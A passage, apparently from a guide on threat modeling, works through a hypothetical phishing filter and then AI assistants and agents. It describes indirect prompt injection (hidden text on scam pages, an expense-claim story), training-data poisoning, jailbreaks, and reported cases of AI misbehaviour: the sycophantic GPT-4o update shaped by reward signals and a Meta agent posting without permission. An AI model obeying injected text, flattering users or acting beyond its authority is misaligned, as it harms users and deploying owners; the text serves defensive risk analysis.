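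The base rate is hard to know exactly, so a team should try several. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, built phishing tests with base rates from 0.05% to 5% to make them more realistic. Here is the filter across that range, with the same classifier:

| Share of visits that are malicious | Correct blocks a day | Wrongful blocks a day | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
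| 0.05% | 23,750 | 249,875 | 91% |
| 0.2% | 95,000 | 249,500 | 72% |
| 5% | 2,375,000 | 237,500 | 9% |

The number of wrongful blocks hardly changes, so a shop's owner is about as likely to lose a visitor in each case, but the protection users get in return varies.

An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups of pages. Chinese-language pages account for 2% of the filter's harmless visits, or 998,000 a day. The filter wrongly blocks 3% of these, or 29,940 a day, which is 12% of all wrongful blocks. The rate for all other pages is about 0.45%, so a visit to a harmless Chinese page is nearly seven times as likely to be blocked. Closing the gap would prevent about 25,000 wrongful blocks a day, but a manager who watches only the overall rate might not think it worth the trouble, because that rate would only fall from 0.5% to 0.45%.

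A model can wrongly flag more legitimate emails in some languages than in others. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, translated 170 legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, wrongly flagged 2.4% of the English versions and an average of 24.1% of the translations. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 10.0% to 13.7%. The sample was small, and machine translation may have made the emails sound odd, so emails originally written in those languages might be wrongly flagged less often.

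### When protecting users means blocking more pages

The team could make the filter stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks a page. Suppose the filter would then catch 98% of malicious visits and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

| | Current setting | Stricter setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious visits blocked | 95,000 | 98,000 | +3,000 |
| Malicious visits missed | 5,000 | 2,000 | −3,000 |
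| Wrongful blocks | 249,500 | 499,000 | +249,500 |

Each extra catch brings about 83 wrongful blocks, while the current setting averages fewer than three per catch. A team that looks only at averages will badly underestimate how many wrongful blocks the last few catches add.

The stricter setting makes sense only if a missed malicious visit does more than 83 times as much harm as a wrongful block. A stolen password can empty a bank account, but most people who open a scam page don't fall for it. If one such visit in 50 ends with a stolen password, the stricter setting prevents 60 thefts a day and causes about 4,200 wrongful blocks for each theft it prevents.

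Even if the team could agree on those numbers, the gains and losses would still go to different people. Employers and their staff get the extra protection, while shop owners lose visitors and get nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify. Such analysis also treats a loss as acceptable if someone else gains enough, and the shop owners may not agree.

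Loosening a filter has a downside too, because it misses more attacks. In *PHISHREV+* (2026), researchers added a rule that changed some phishing verdicts to "legitimate". One classifier's false positives fell from 52 to 38, but its misses rose from 44 to 146, or about seven extra misses for each false alarm avoided. An exception for unusually long addresses reduced the misses to 101. The ratio depends on the mix of pages in the test, so the filter's team would have to measure its own.

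### Explaining a block without helping scammers

The owner of a blocked shop wants to know what to change. Galinkin notes that people like such explanations because they show how to get a different result next time. But scammers want the same information. If the notice says that a page's checkout code resembles code that thieves use, both an honest owner and a thief can replace that code.

How much a scammer gains from learning why a site was blocked depends on the reason. Checkout code can be rewritten in an afternoon, but a scammer can't quickly change a new site's age, so the operator can tell owners that their site's age counted against them without helping scammers much. If most of the signals the classifier uses are easy to fake once known, keeping them secret only delays scammers, who can also discover them by trial and error.

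The operator could give everyone a short notice with the general reason and a way to appeal, and give the details only to owners who prove they control the site and whose pages a reviewer has found harmless. The review has to come before the details are shared because a scammer can prove ownership too. This is slower for honest owners, but much better than giving them no explanation.

An explanation can also mislead. Galinkin cites research in which a modeler made a biased classifier produce innocent-looking explanations, so the operator should not treat a plausible explanation as evidence that a block was fair. A reviewer will often learn more by looking at the page itself. Galinkin also warns that some explanations may reveal private training data.

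### Choosing a remedy

Shostack prefers to address security problems by redesigning the system, then by using a standard fix, then by inventing a special one with caution, and lastly by accepting the risk, only as policy allows. This order also suits harm to people fairly well, though the standard fixes are different.

Changing the target or a feature is the closest thing to a redesign. It can remove the cause of a harm, so the operator doesn't have to keep correcting the results. *Know Your Phish* (2015) reports false positive rates between 0.05% and 0.4% across six languages for a detector meant to work in any language. The highest rate is still eight times the lowest, but it is far below the filter's 3% for Chinese pages. However, the operator has to retrain the classifier, and the new one may catch fewer scams.

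Moving the threshold is quick and easy, but it mostly shifts harm from one group to another. The team could raise the threshold for Chinese pages alone, which would reduce wrongful blocks of those pages. Scammers might then add hidden Chinese text to their pages to qualify for the higher threshold.

Showing a warning instead of blocking a page lets people reach harmless pages, but they stop believing warnings that are usually wrong. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) suggests that users may lose trust in a detector faster if it flags real bank or webmail pages than if it occasionally misses a phishing page, though this wasn't measured.

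The team might block the highest-scoring pages and show warnings for the rest. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also covers responses between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. If 80,000 of the malicious visits and 20,000 of the harmless ones scored high enough for a block, 80% of the blocks would be correct. But the other 244,500 visits would get warnings, and 94% of those would be wrong, so users would soon click through them without reading.

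Human review before each block would catch many mistakes if the team had enough reviewers. At one minute per block, reviewing 344,500 blocks would take about 720 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing pages instead of visits is more realistic. If each blocked page gets 50 visits, there are 6,890 pages to check, which would take about 15 people.

Those reviewers would still see mostly false alarms. Axelsson cites studies of industrial plants suggesting that operators lose faith in an alarm long before half its warnings are false, though he found no such experiments in computer security. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf warns that vague talk of a "human in the loop" can hide risks, so the team should specify what reviewers look at and what they can overturn. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions, but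 acknowledges that requiring approval adds work. For the filter, a reviewer's time is better used deciding whether to suspend a student than whether to block an ordinary page.

Appeals take less staff time than reviewing everything, because staff look only at cases where someone objects. One successful appeal also helps every later visitor to the page. But an appeal comes after the harm, and most people won't file one. If users report one wrongful block in a hundred, reviewers get about 2,500 reports a day and never hear about the other 247,000. Appeals therefore work best alongside another remedy.

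Restricting the filter to riskier pages can reduce the share of its blocks that are wrong. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting fraud checks to important moments, such as a large transfer, because a greater share of those cases will be attacks. The filter could likewise check only pages that ask for a password or offer a download. If these pages account for 90% of malicious visits but only 4% of harmless ones, and the error rates stay the same, the filter would make 85,500 correct blocks and 9,980 wrongful ones, so only about 10% of blocks would be wrong. It would catch 9,500 fewer malicious visits than before.

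That estimate is probably too optimistic, because real login pages look more like fake ones than news articles do. But even if the false positive rate on these pages were 2%, there would be only about 40,000 wrongful blocks a day.

Without the classifier, the operator would fall back on the published list of malicious addresses. If that list would block 60,000 malicious visits and 1,000 harmless ones, the classifier blocks 35,000 more malicious visits and 248,500 more harmless ones, or about seven harmless visits for each additional malicious one. Some employers might accept that ratio, but a school whose students need the pages for homework might prefer the list. When a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm, Microsoft advises rethinking the feature rather than accepting the risk by default.

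For this filter, the figures support restricting the checks first and then retraining without the features that cause mistakes on Chinese pages. Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes. A stricter threshold is hard to justify unless the team has good evidence that missed scams do far more harm than it assumed.

### Recording the risks that remain

Some wrongful blocks will remain whatever remedies the team chooses. Safety engineers call this remaining risk "residual risk", and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

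Each risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and the team has to explain why it didn't reduce the risk further. The common standard of how much risk the organization can bear without endangering its own stability is wrong here, because the filter's operator could ruin a hundred small shops and remain stable.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a risk register should document the scope and assumptions behind each risk, how the team identified it, and any later changes. Khlaaf's template adds a rating before and after the remedies. Neither is quite enough for a harm that falls on outsiders, so the record should also name the people who bear it and the person who accepted it on their behalf. An entry for the Chinese-language pages might look like this:

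| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm and who bears it | Users can't open harmless Chinese-language pages, and the pages' owners lose visitors |
| Scope | Office customers only, because nobody has tested the filter in schools |
| Size before the remedy, and the evidence | About 29,900 wrongful blocks a day, from a sample that Chinese readers checked |
| Remedy and remaining size | Retraining without the language feature, which leaves about 10,000 a day |
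| Main uncertainty | The sample included few small shops |
| Remedies rejected, and why | A separate threshold, because scammers could exploit it |
| Reason for accepting the rest | Further retraining missed too many scams in tests |
| Who accepted it | The head of product, by name, after talking to six shop owners |
| Response if it gets worse | Show warnings instead of blocks if the rate for any language exceeds 1.5% |
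| When to look again | After each new classifier, and in six months at the latest |

Recording the rejected remedies and the reasons for rejecting them is easy to forget, but it will save time when somebody proposes one again. It also lets a later team notice when a reason no longer applies.

The record should keep the original figures as well as the latest ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a "boiling frog" problem, in which developers compare each new model only with a recent one and don't notice the total risk rising. If each monthly update of the filter caused 2% more wrongful blocks than the one before, every update would look acceptable, but after a year wrongful blocks would be up 27%.

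## Systems that write text or take actions

The web filter's team could list the harms of its classifier's mistakes because every mistake is either a wrongful block or a missed scam. The harms of a language model's mistakes are harder to list because it can be wrong in many more ways, and people use it for purposes its makers never considered.

Suppose the operator adds an assistant to the filter. When a shop owner complains about a block, this language model reads the complaint and the page and drafts a reply. The draft might invent a reason for the block, tell a scammer which signals to change, or promise compensation. It might also be accurate but too technical for the owner to follow. The team could measure how often reviewers reject drafts, but a draft rejected for a clumsy sentence would count the same as one rejected for a promise that costs the operator thousands of dollars.

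The operator might later turn the assistant into an agent, a model that acts through software tools. The agent could search the log, exempt a page from blocking and email the owner. Nobody would have to approve a draft any more, so if the agent wrongly exempted a scam page, every customer could open it.

### What Microsoft thinks has changed

In 2026 Microsoft gave three reasons why AI, especially AI that generates text or acts, needs a different kind of threat modeling.

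The same input can produce different answers on different occasions, so one good answer proves little. If an assistant promises compensation in one of every 1,000 replies to a complaint, a tester who submits that complaint 20 times has only about a 2% chance of seeing the promise.

The second is that the assistant receives the operator's instructions and the web page's text as a single stream of input. Ordinary software treats a web page as data, but the assistant's developers trained it to be helpful and follow instructions. The filter's diagram shows a trust boundary between the websites and the filter, but the model processes text from both sides together. Microsoft says AI systems collapse the boundaries that conventional software relies on. It wants teams to treat the step that assembles the model's input as a security boundary too, so the team should add that step to the diagram.

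Third, tools and memory let a failure spread. If a scammer convinces the agent that a certain web designer is trustworthy and the agent saves that as a note, it may exempt every page the designer makes from scrutiny.

Variation is the most familiar of these, because the team already had to treat the classifier's errors as rates. Mixing instructions with data is a bigger change, because it makes the team's diagram less reliable for finding attacks.

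The team can decide what the system must never do, as Microsoft recommends, even though it can't list every possible output. For example, the agent must never send log entries to outsiders or promise money. Telling the model these rules is weak protection. Giving the agent no access to the log is safer, as is having an ordinary program hold back any email that mentions a payment. Microsoft's other suggestions are also meant to limit the damage when the model misunderstands. They include giving the agent only the tools it needs, marking outside text as untrusted, and checking outputs before any data leave the system.

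### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text into a chat (direct injection) or put it in a document, image or web page that the model processes (indirect injection). Some attackers spread the instructions over several messages to get past filters.

The text needn't look like a command. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) imagines an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve employees' extravagant expenses than to argue. He expects that if a language model processes the claims and there are no other controls, the company will pay for a stay at the Ritz. Similarly, a scammer could hide a sentence on a page saying that a reviewer has already approved the page.

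A scammer who injects instructions into the agent can do anything the agent's tools allow, while evading the classifier produces only one wrong label. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel raises the same concern that an injection, which used to produce a bad answer, can now set off a chain of actions.

Shostack calls prompt injection currently unsolvable because models have no reliable way to separate commands from data. But models have become much harder to attack. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios when two extra safeguards were on. One scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without them, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. In a broader test by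 the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model.

Even if those scenarios were typical, no successes in 129 would be consistent with a true rate of about 2%. Anthropic said of an earlier model that a 1% success rate still represented meaningful risk. If 10,000 scam pages attempted prompt injection against the filter's agent, a 1% success rate would mean 100 wrongful exemptions.

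The success rate also depends on where the model runs. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, now an old model, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The filter's team therefore can't rely on a supplier's figure from a different setting.

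Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes two rules of thumb for designers. The developer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of the three unless a person approves its actions.

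The filter's agent has all three, because it searches the log, reads strangers' pages and sends emails. Removing its access to the log would protect employees' browsing records, but a scammer could still get a page exempted. Fogel likewise notes that attacks can work with only two of the properties, so an agent that follows the rule isn't necessarily safe.

Lists of approved commands can fail too. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that normally harmless commands ran malicious code. The approved list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking for approval.

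### Shostack's checklist for language models

PHANTOM-B is a checklist of eight problems for teams that build a language model into a product, whether they run the model themselves or pay a supplier for access. The examples below apply it to the filter's assistant. The last column sorts the items by the direction of harm, which Shostack doesn't do.

| Item | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hidden text on a scam page persuades the agent to exempt it | Both |
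| Hallucination (false output) | A reply blames code that isn't on the owner's page | Harm from the system |
| Anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person) | An owner trusts the assistant because it sounds sympathetic, or engineers expect it to feel bound by a rule | Both |
| Non-explainability | Nobody can tell an owner why the agent refused an exemption | Harm from the system |
| Training issues | The model learned false claims about a shop-building program, by accident or because someone planted them | Both |
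| Over-reliance | Staff approve drafts without reading them, or let the agent change any setting | Both |
| Missing security engineering | The agent's password is visible to every employee | Threat to the system |
| Biases | Owners who write in Somali get less helpful replies | Harm from the system |

Unlike STRIDE's categories, six of these eight can hurt someone without an attacker. Only prompt injection and missing security engineering normally need one.

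According to research that Shostack cites, an attacker may need only about 250 documents to poison a language model, across a wide range of model sizes. A team that buys a model can't repair its training data, but can consider the risk of poisoning when choosing a supplier. Non-explainability means that a model asked why it made a mistake will produce a plausible story, so the team needs its own record of what the model received and did.

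Shostack also warns against relying on instructions such as "do not do X". His paper says they might make X more likely, and *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026) says they tend to backfire, but neither gives evidence.

The checklist now has a separate item for bias, six years after Shostack criticized Microsoft's guidance for barely covering it. But he describes bias as a threat to the business, which may give bad answers, appear to give them, or break the law. A team using the checklist would therefore consider a rejected job applicant mainly as a legal risk. The team should also use a list of the people the system affects.

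By design, PHANTOM-B leaves out threats that matter only to companies training models, and it includes no defenses. It also omits most of what ordinary security work should catch, so a team still needs STRIDE for the rest of the system. The eight items are prompts for finding problems, and Shostack doesn't expect every problem to fit neatly under one. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says a team can apply the checklist in under an hour. He developed it with large cloud companies and banks, but gives no figures on how many problems teams find or miss with it.

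### Harm through ordinary use

Microsoft names three ways people misuse AI by accident. They may overestimate it, treating its answers as expert judgment. They may use it outside its intended setting or assume it has safeguards it lacks. They may over-rely on it, accepting wrong or incomplete answers.

All three could happen with the filter's assistant. An owner might mistake its guess about suspicious code for a professional security check and pay someone to rebuild the shop. A school might use its summaries of blocked pages to decide which students to discipline. The operator's own staff might stop reading its drafts after approving a hundred good ones.

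Microsoft usually attributes overreliance to designs that make errors hard to spot, while Shostack emphasizes that accepting an answer saves time and money and can let people avoid responsibility. These explanations are compatible, because people are more likely to check an answer when checking is quick. If the assistant's draft says that a page contains suspicious code, the screen could show that code beside the sentence, so that a reviewer would see at once if the code was missing.

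For systems that support important decisions, Microsoft recommends showing uncertainty and adding safeguards against overreliance. A standard disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes is a poor way to show uncertainty, because it appears under every answer, right or wrong.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, could see by April 27 that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

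OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the training system scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had been restraining flattery. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

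The company had several checks before release, and each had a gap:

| Check | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | The results were generally good, but no release test measured flattery |
| Experts trying the model by hand | Some felt its behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery |
| Safety tests | They mostly covered malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health |
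| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |

In the user trial, a person whose impulsive plan the model praised may well have given it a thumbs-up, so the trial counted some of the harm as success. Counting the filter's correct blocks can hide harm in the same way.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. In terms of Shostack's four questions, the company knew what could go wrong but hadn't done enough about it. The experts were uneasy about the update, but the test results were good, and OpenAI chose to release it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

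OpenAI then said it would add tests for flattery to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. Its other promises included an optional early trial for interested users, more weight for hands-on testing, and notes on known limitations with every update. This is OpenAI's own account, written within days of the event, and it doesn't estimate how many people the update harmed.

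### When an agent harms its owner

An agent can harm the company that deploys it. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that tests of agents mostly check whether a criminal could use one against other people, and neglect harm to the "owner". They use "owner" to mean whoever deploys the agent, gives it access to resources, and is accountable for what it does.

Their definition compares the state of the owner's affairs before the agent acts, *s*₀, with the state afterwards, *s*′. If *U* measures how good a state is for the owner, owner-harm occurs when

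*U*(*s*′) < *U*(*s*₀), and at least one of the agent's actions helped cause the change.

The harm is direct when the agent is the immediate cause, and indirect when an attacker manipulates the agent into causing it. Zhang and Jiang list eight kinds: leaked passwords and other credentials, exposed infrastructure, privacy breaches, leaked confidential business information, destroyed data, data sent out without authorization through permitted tools, hijacking by an attacker, and actions beyond the agent's authority. In March 2026, for example, a Meta agent posted on an internal forum without permission and exposed operational data for two hours.

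Owner-harm can be both harm to a system and harm from it. If the filter's agent deletes the training data, for example, the system has damaged itself. The team can record such cases under both headings.

The definition is very broad. When an agent pays a refund the company owes, the company has less money, so the payment counts as harm unless *U* also includes the value of meeting obligations. Protecting the owner can also conflict with protecting everyone else. If the filter's agent rejected every complaint, the operator might save money while honest shops stayed blocked, and a check for owner-harm alone would not detect the harm to those shops.

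Zhang and Jiang tested their own safety system, which combines fixed rules with a language model. They used two existing sets of scenarios: AgentHarm, which covers general crimes such as fraud and harassment, and AgentDojo, in which injected instructions make an agent take actions such as transferring money. For comparison, they asked a plain language model whether each action was harmful.

| Scenarios | Their system caught | The plain model caught |
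|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, 176 harmful scenarios | 100% | 62.7% |
| AgentDojo, 27 injection tasks | 14.8% (4 tasks) | 59.3% (16 tasks) |

Their system detected ordinary crime much better than owner-harm, but the plain model did almost equally well on both. Zhang and Jiang conclude that their rules caused the gap, rather than owner-harm being harder to detect. They had written the rules for the tools in AgentHarm, such as system commands, and the rules didn't cover tools for sending money or email. Zhang and Jiang may still overstate the plain model's advantage, because on AgentDojo it was given the injected goal, not the agent's individual actions. The plain model also wrongly flagged about 16% of AgentHarm's harmless scenarios, while their system flagged none.

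AgentDojo is also an imperfect test of harm to owners. Its tasks include stealing a user's money or passport details, and the user may not be the company that deployed the agent. The plain model's instructions referred to harm "to the user".

The system caught 75.3% of 300 further scenarios written for the study. Adding a check of files and sequences of actions raised this to 85.3%. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of 150 harmless scenarios. But Zhang and Jiang wrote these scenarios after tuning the system, and only one of them labeled the cases, so they treat the results as diagnostic.

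The paper's most useful idea is that a safety check needs to know the owner's situation. Emailing a file to an outside address may be routine for one company and a serious leak for another. The check therefore needs a record of what belongs to the owner, whom the owner trusts with it, and what the agent may do without asking. Supplying more text may not be enough. When Zhang and Jiang added the user's request to their system's input, the system caught only one of 12 AgentDojo tasks. They suspect the system needs an explicit step that compares the request with the action.

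### Attacks and harmful content in one scheme

The networking company Cisco has tried to put attacks and harmful output in one catalogue. In Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025), Amy Chang, who leads AI security research at Cisco, calls the existing frameworks "insufficient". MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, for instance, doesn't cover harmful content.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 more specific subtechniques. It separately describes 25 types of harmful content, including hate speech, scams, unauthorized medical advice and hallucinations, and classifies all 25 as subtechniques under one of the attacker objectives.

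Listing attacks and harmful content in one catalogue is useful when an attack can produce that content. The catalogue includes five ways to jailbreak a model, or get it to ignore its safety rules. A team could test whether each jailbreak produces each of the 25 types of content, which would make 125 combinations. With separate lists, one group might test the jailbreaks and another the content, and neither might test them together.

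The arrangement works less well for accidents. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful content doesn't always result from an attack, yet they list hallucinations under attackers' objectives. If the filter's assistant gives an honest owner a false reason for a block, nobody wanted that to happen, so a team that asks who would pursue each objective could easily miss it.

A list of content types also omits harms that depend on who is using the system. None of the 25 types clearly covers flattery, overreliance, or worse service for speakers of some languages. The GPT-4o update might have passed a test for every type, because praising a plan is harmful only in some circumstances. PHANTOM-B is much shorter, but someone using it is more likely to consider these harms because it includes items on overreliance and bias.

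### What developers thought of the new methods

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests three threat modeling methods on a real product from a small or medium-sized company. The product reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them with the help of language models. The researchers applied the methods themselves, then compared the results with OWASP's list of ten leading risks for applications that use language models.

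One of the ten risks didn't apply to the product. Of the other nine, all three methods found data leaks, poisoning and excessive use of computing power. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI (the tool by von der Assen and colleagues) also found prompt injection, but AIaaS, which is based on STRIDE, did not. None found supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of its instructions, misinformation, or the danger of giving a model too much power.

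Leaving supply-chain weaknesses out of a threat model is a serious omission, because a team can examine its own prompts and data carefully and still install a compromised package. In March 2026, a version of LiteLLM containing a backdoor was online for three hours. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time of the package, which connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models.

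Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every measure, including the effort they thought it would take, probably because it automates part of the work. They gave all three methods their lowest scores for finding problems that involve people, such as overreliance. ADMIn's focus on attacks against models was less relevant to them because the company buys its models from a supplier.

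The developers most valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have caught the leaks on its own. Their main concern was fitting the work into their normal routine. They asked for templates, a short training session, a connection to their task tracker, and clear responsibility for each job.

The study is small, and the developers judged the methods without using them, so their ratings of effort are guesses. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend adding supply-chain risks to the methods, providing checklists, and marking on the diagram where a model's mistakes could spread and who should check them. They don't report whether the company adopted any of the methods.

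## How well the practice works, and how it fails

The fact that seven developers liked a report is weak evidence for threat modeling. Better evidence comes from counting the threats a team finds, gets wrong and misses, or from following an organization to see what changes. Researchers have done both for security, though mostly with students and on a small scale. Tests of tools for predicting harm to people have usually ended before any product was released to the public.

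### What students find with STRIDE

Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 final-year master's students in computer science. Over three years, teams of about four applied STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation. Security experts listed which threats in a published catalogue applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports against that list.

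| | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |

The students in the third year analyzed a version of the system with login and permission controls, and drew much larger diagrams. The rate of 1.8 threats per hour excludes the time spent writing up the threats. Including that time lowers the rate to 0.9.

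Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more threats. The students rated the steps of STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty and didn't seem to realize how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to do better, so a team's confidence isn't a good reason to trust its list.

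The experts counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system, and had no example in the team's report. Some of the missed threats may have been minor, and the study can't show how many would have led to a successful attack. A threat also had to match something in the catalogue to count as correct, so the marking penalized original answers. If a team had listed the wrongful rejection of an honest advertiser's advertisement, the experts would presumably have marked it wrong.

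Students may do worse than professionals, who know more about real attacks. But these students had over seven hours of lectures, not all of them on STRIDE, while most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of training in threat modeling.

Some evidence suggests that the exercise helped. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they all assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards they added requirements that sessions expire and that customers be able to check they had reached the real site. With only four teams and no control group, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from STRIDE and how much from looking at the system again.

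### Does the version of STRIDE matter?

A team can apply STRIDE to each part of the diagram separately, or to each exchange between two parts, such as a device sending a command to a gateway. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared these versions by giving 45 students, mostly working in pairs, about two hours to analyze a home monitoring system. The earlier experiment had 110 students.

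| | Each part | Each exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour, original experiment | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Correct threats per hour, repeat | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong, original experiment | 38% | 42% |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong, repeat | 60% | 57% |

Examining each part did slightly better in the original experiment and slightly worse in the repeat, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also ran a statistical test for equivalence, but the results were too uncertain to show that the versions are equally good.

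The error rates are much higher than those of the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study, partly because an entry was marked wrong if it lacked a description or an assumption. Some pairs listed dozens of threat categories with nothing beside them. One pair had seven correct entries and 63 wrong ones.

Mbaka and Tuma didn't count missed threats, although the original experiment had found a significant difference between the versions on that measure. On this evidence, a team might as well use whichever version it prefers.

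### Ranking risks before or after the search

Professionals may benefit more from deciding what matters before they look for threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed seven experts from the vehicle industry as they analyzed a phone app that updates vehicle software. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end. A team of four, including a trainee, used a version that ranks the assets first and then skips threats to the less important ones. Each team had six hours.

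| | Ranked last | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Correct, high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct, medium or low priority | 8 | 5 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The team that ranked first found twice as many high-priority threats, including all four that the other team found. It didn't find them any sooner, because it spent most of the first day adding information to its diagram.

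With only two teams, the difference could easily be due to the people. The team that ranked last finished about an hour early and might have found more if it had continued. In one vague entry, it wrote that the phone could be hacked but didn't explain how. The other team described what an attacker would collect and what that would give them access to.

Ranking first seems riskier for harm to people. A team can safely skip a person's losses only if it already understands those losses. The web filter's team might well have ranked shop owners near the bottom before it thought about how a block affects them.

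### What changed in New York

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues followed an organization after the analysis was over. In 2017 they taught threat modeling to 25 of the 67 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. None of the 25 had used a threat modeling method before.

Participants learned a method from military planning called Center of Gravity, in which each person identifies the asset their work most depends on, lists what could stop it from working, and plans defenses. They attended an hour-long class and then an hour-long individual session, in which they took an average of 37 minutes to produce a plan. They proposed 147 measures in total. They said about a third were new, a third improved on existing defenses, and the city already had the rest.

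After 30 days, 20 of the 25 said they used the ideas in their daily work, and 21 had put at least one of their measures into practice. After 120 days, the researchers could measure the effect of three changes:

- The city had installed 1,331 sensors on computers it hadn't monitored before. These detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- A second login step on 80 accounts had stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
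- The city had invited outside researchers to look for flaws in a public website for 24 hours. They found three, which the city fixed.

These are real improvements, but it isn't clear that the city needed threat modeling to make them. Stevens and colleagues tested no other method, and a consultant might have quickly recommended a second login step. They point out that the city already followed official security standards and still hadn't taken these steps, which is a fair argument for having staff examine their own systems, though perhaps not for this particular method. The participants were also volunteers, and may have been keener than other staff.

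The participants considered accidents as well as attacks. Several worried about typing errors in important settings, and the city now requires a second person to check some changes to those settings. But the method is for finding what could stop an asset from working. It would not lead anyone to ask whether a working system could treat a resident unfairly.

### A test on software with known flaws

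Experts can overlook threats too, so their lists are an imperfect standard for judging other people's. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) instead used two applications deliberately built with flaws. One is AzureGoat, a cloud application, and the other is an imitation online bank with 63 known flaws, 10 of them in its AI customer support.

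ThreMoLIA's developers compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram. ThreMoLIA uses GPT-5, now an old language model, and catalogues of threats such as MITRE ATLAS. An expert judged whether each known flaw matched a threat on each tool's list.

| Program | Known flaws | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA, without extra documents | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
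| AzureGoat | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation bank | 63 | 35 | 46 | 58 |
| Both | 70 | 39 | 53 | 65 |

For the bank, the best result combines two runs in which ThreMoLIA also received extra project documents. The fairest comparison is therefore 53 against 39, still a clear lead. Microsoft's tool missed all 10 AI flaws, which the best version of ThreMoLIA found. A team that relies on a general STRIDE tool for an AI product could miss such flaws too.

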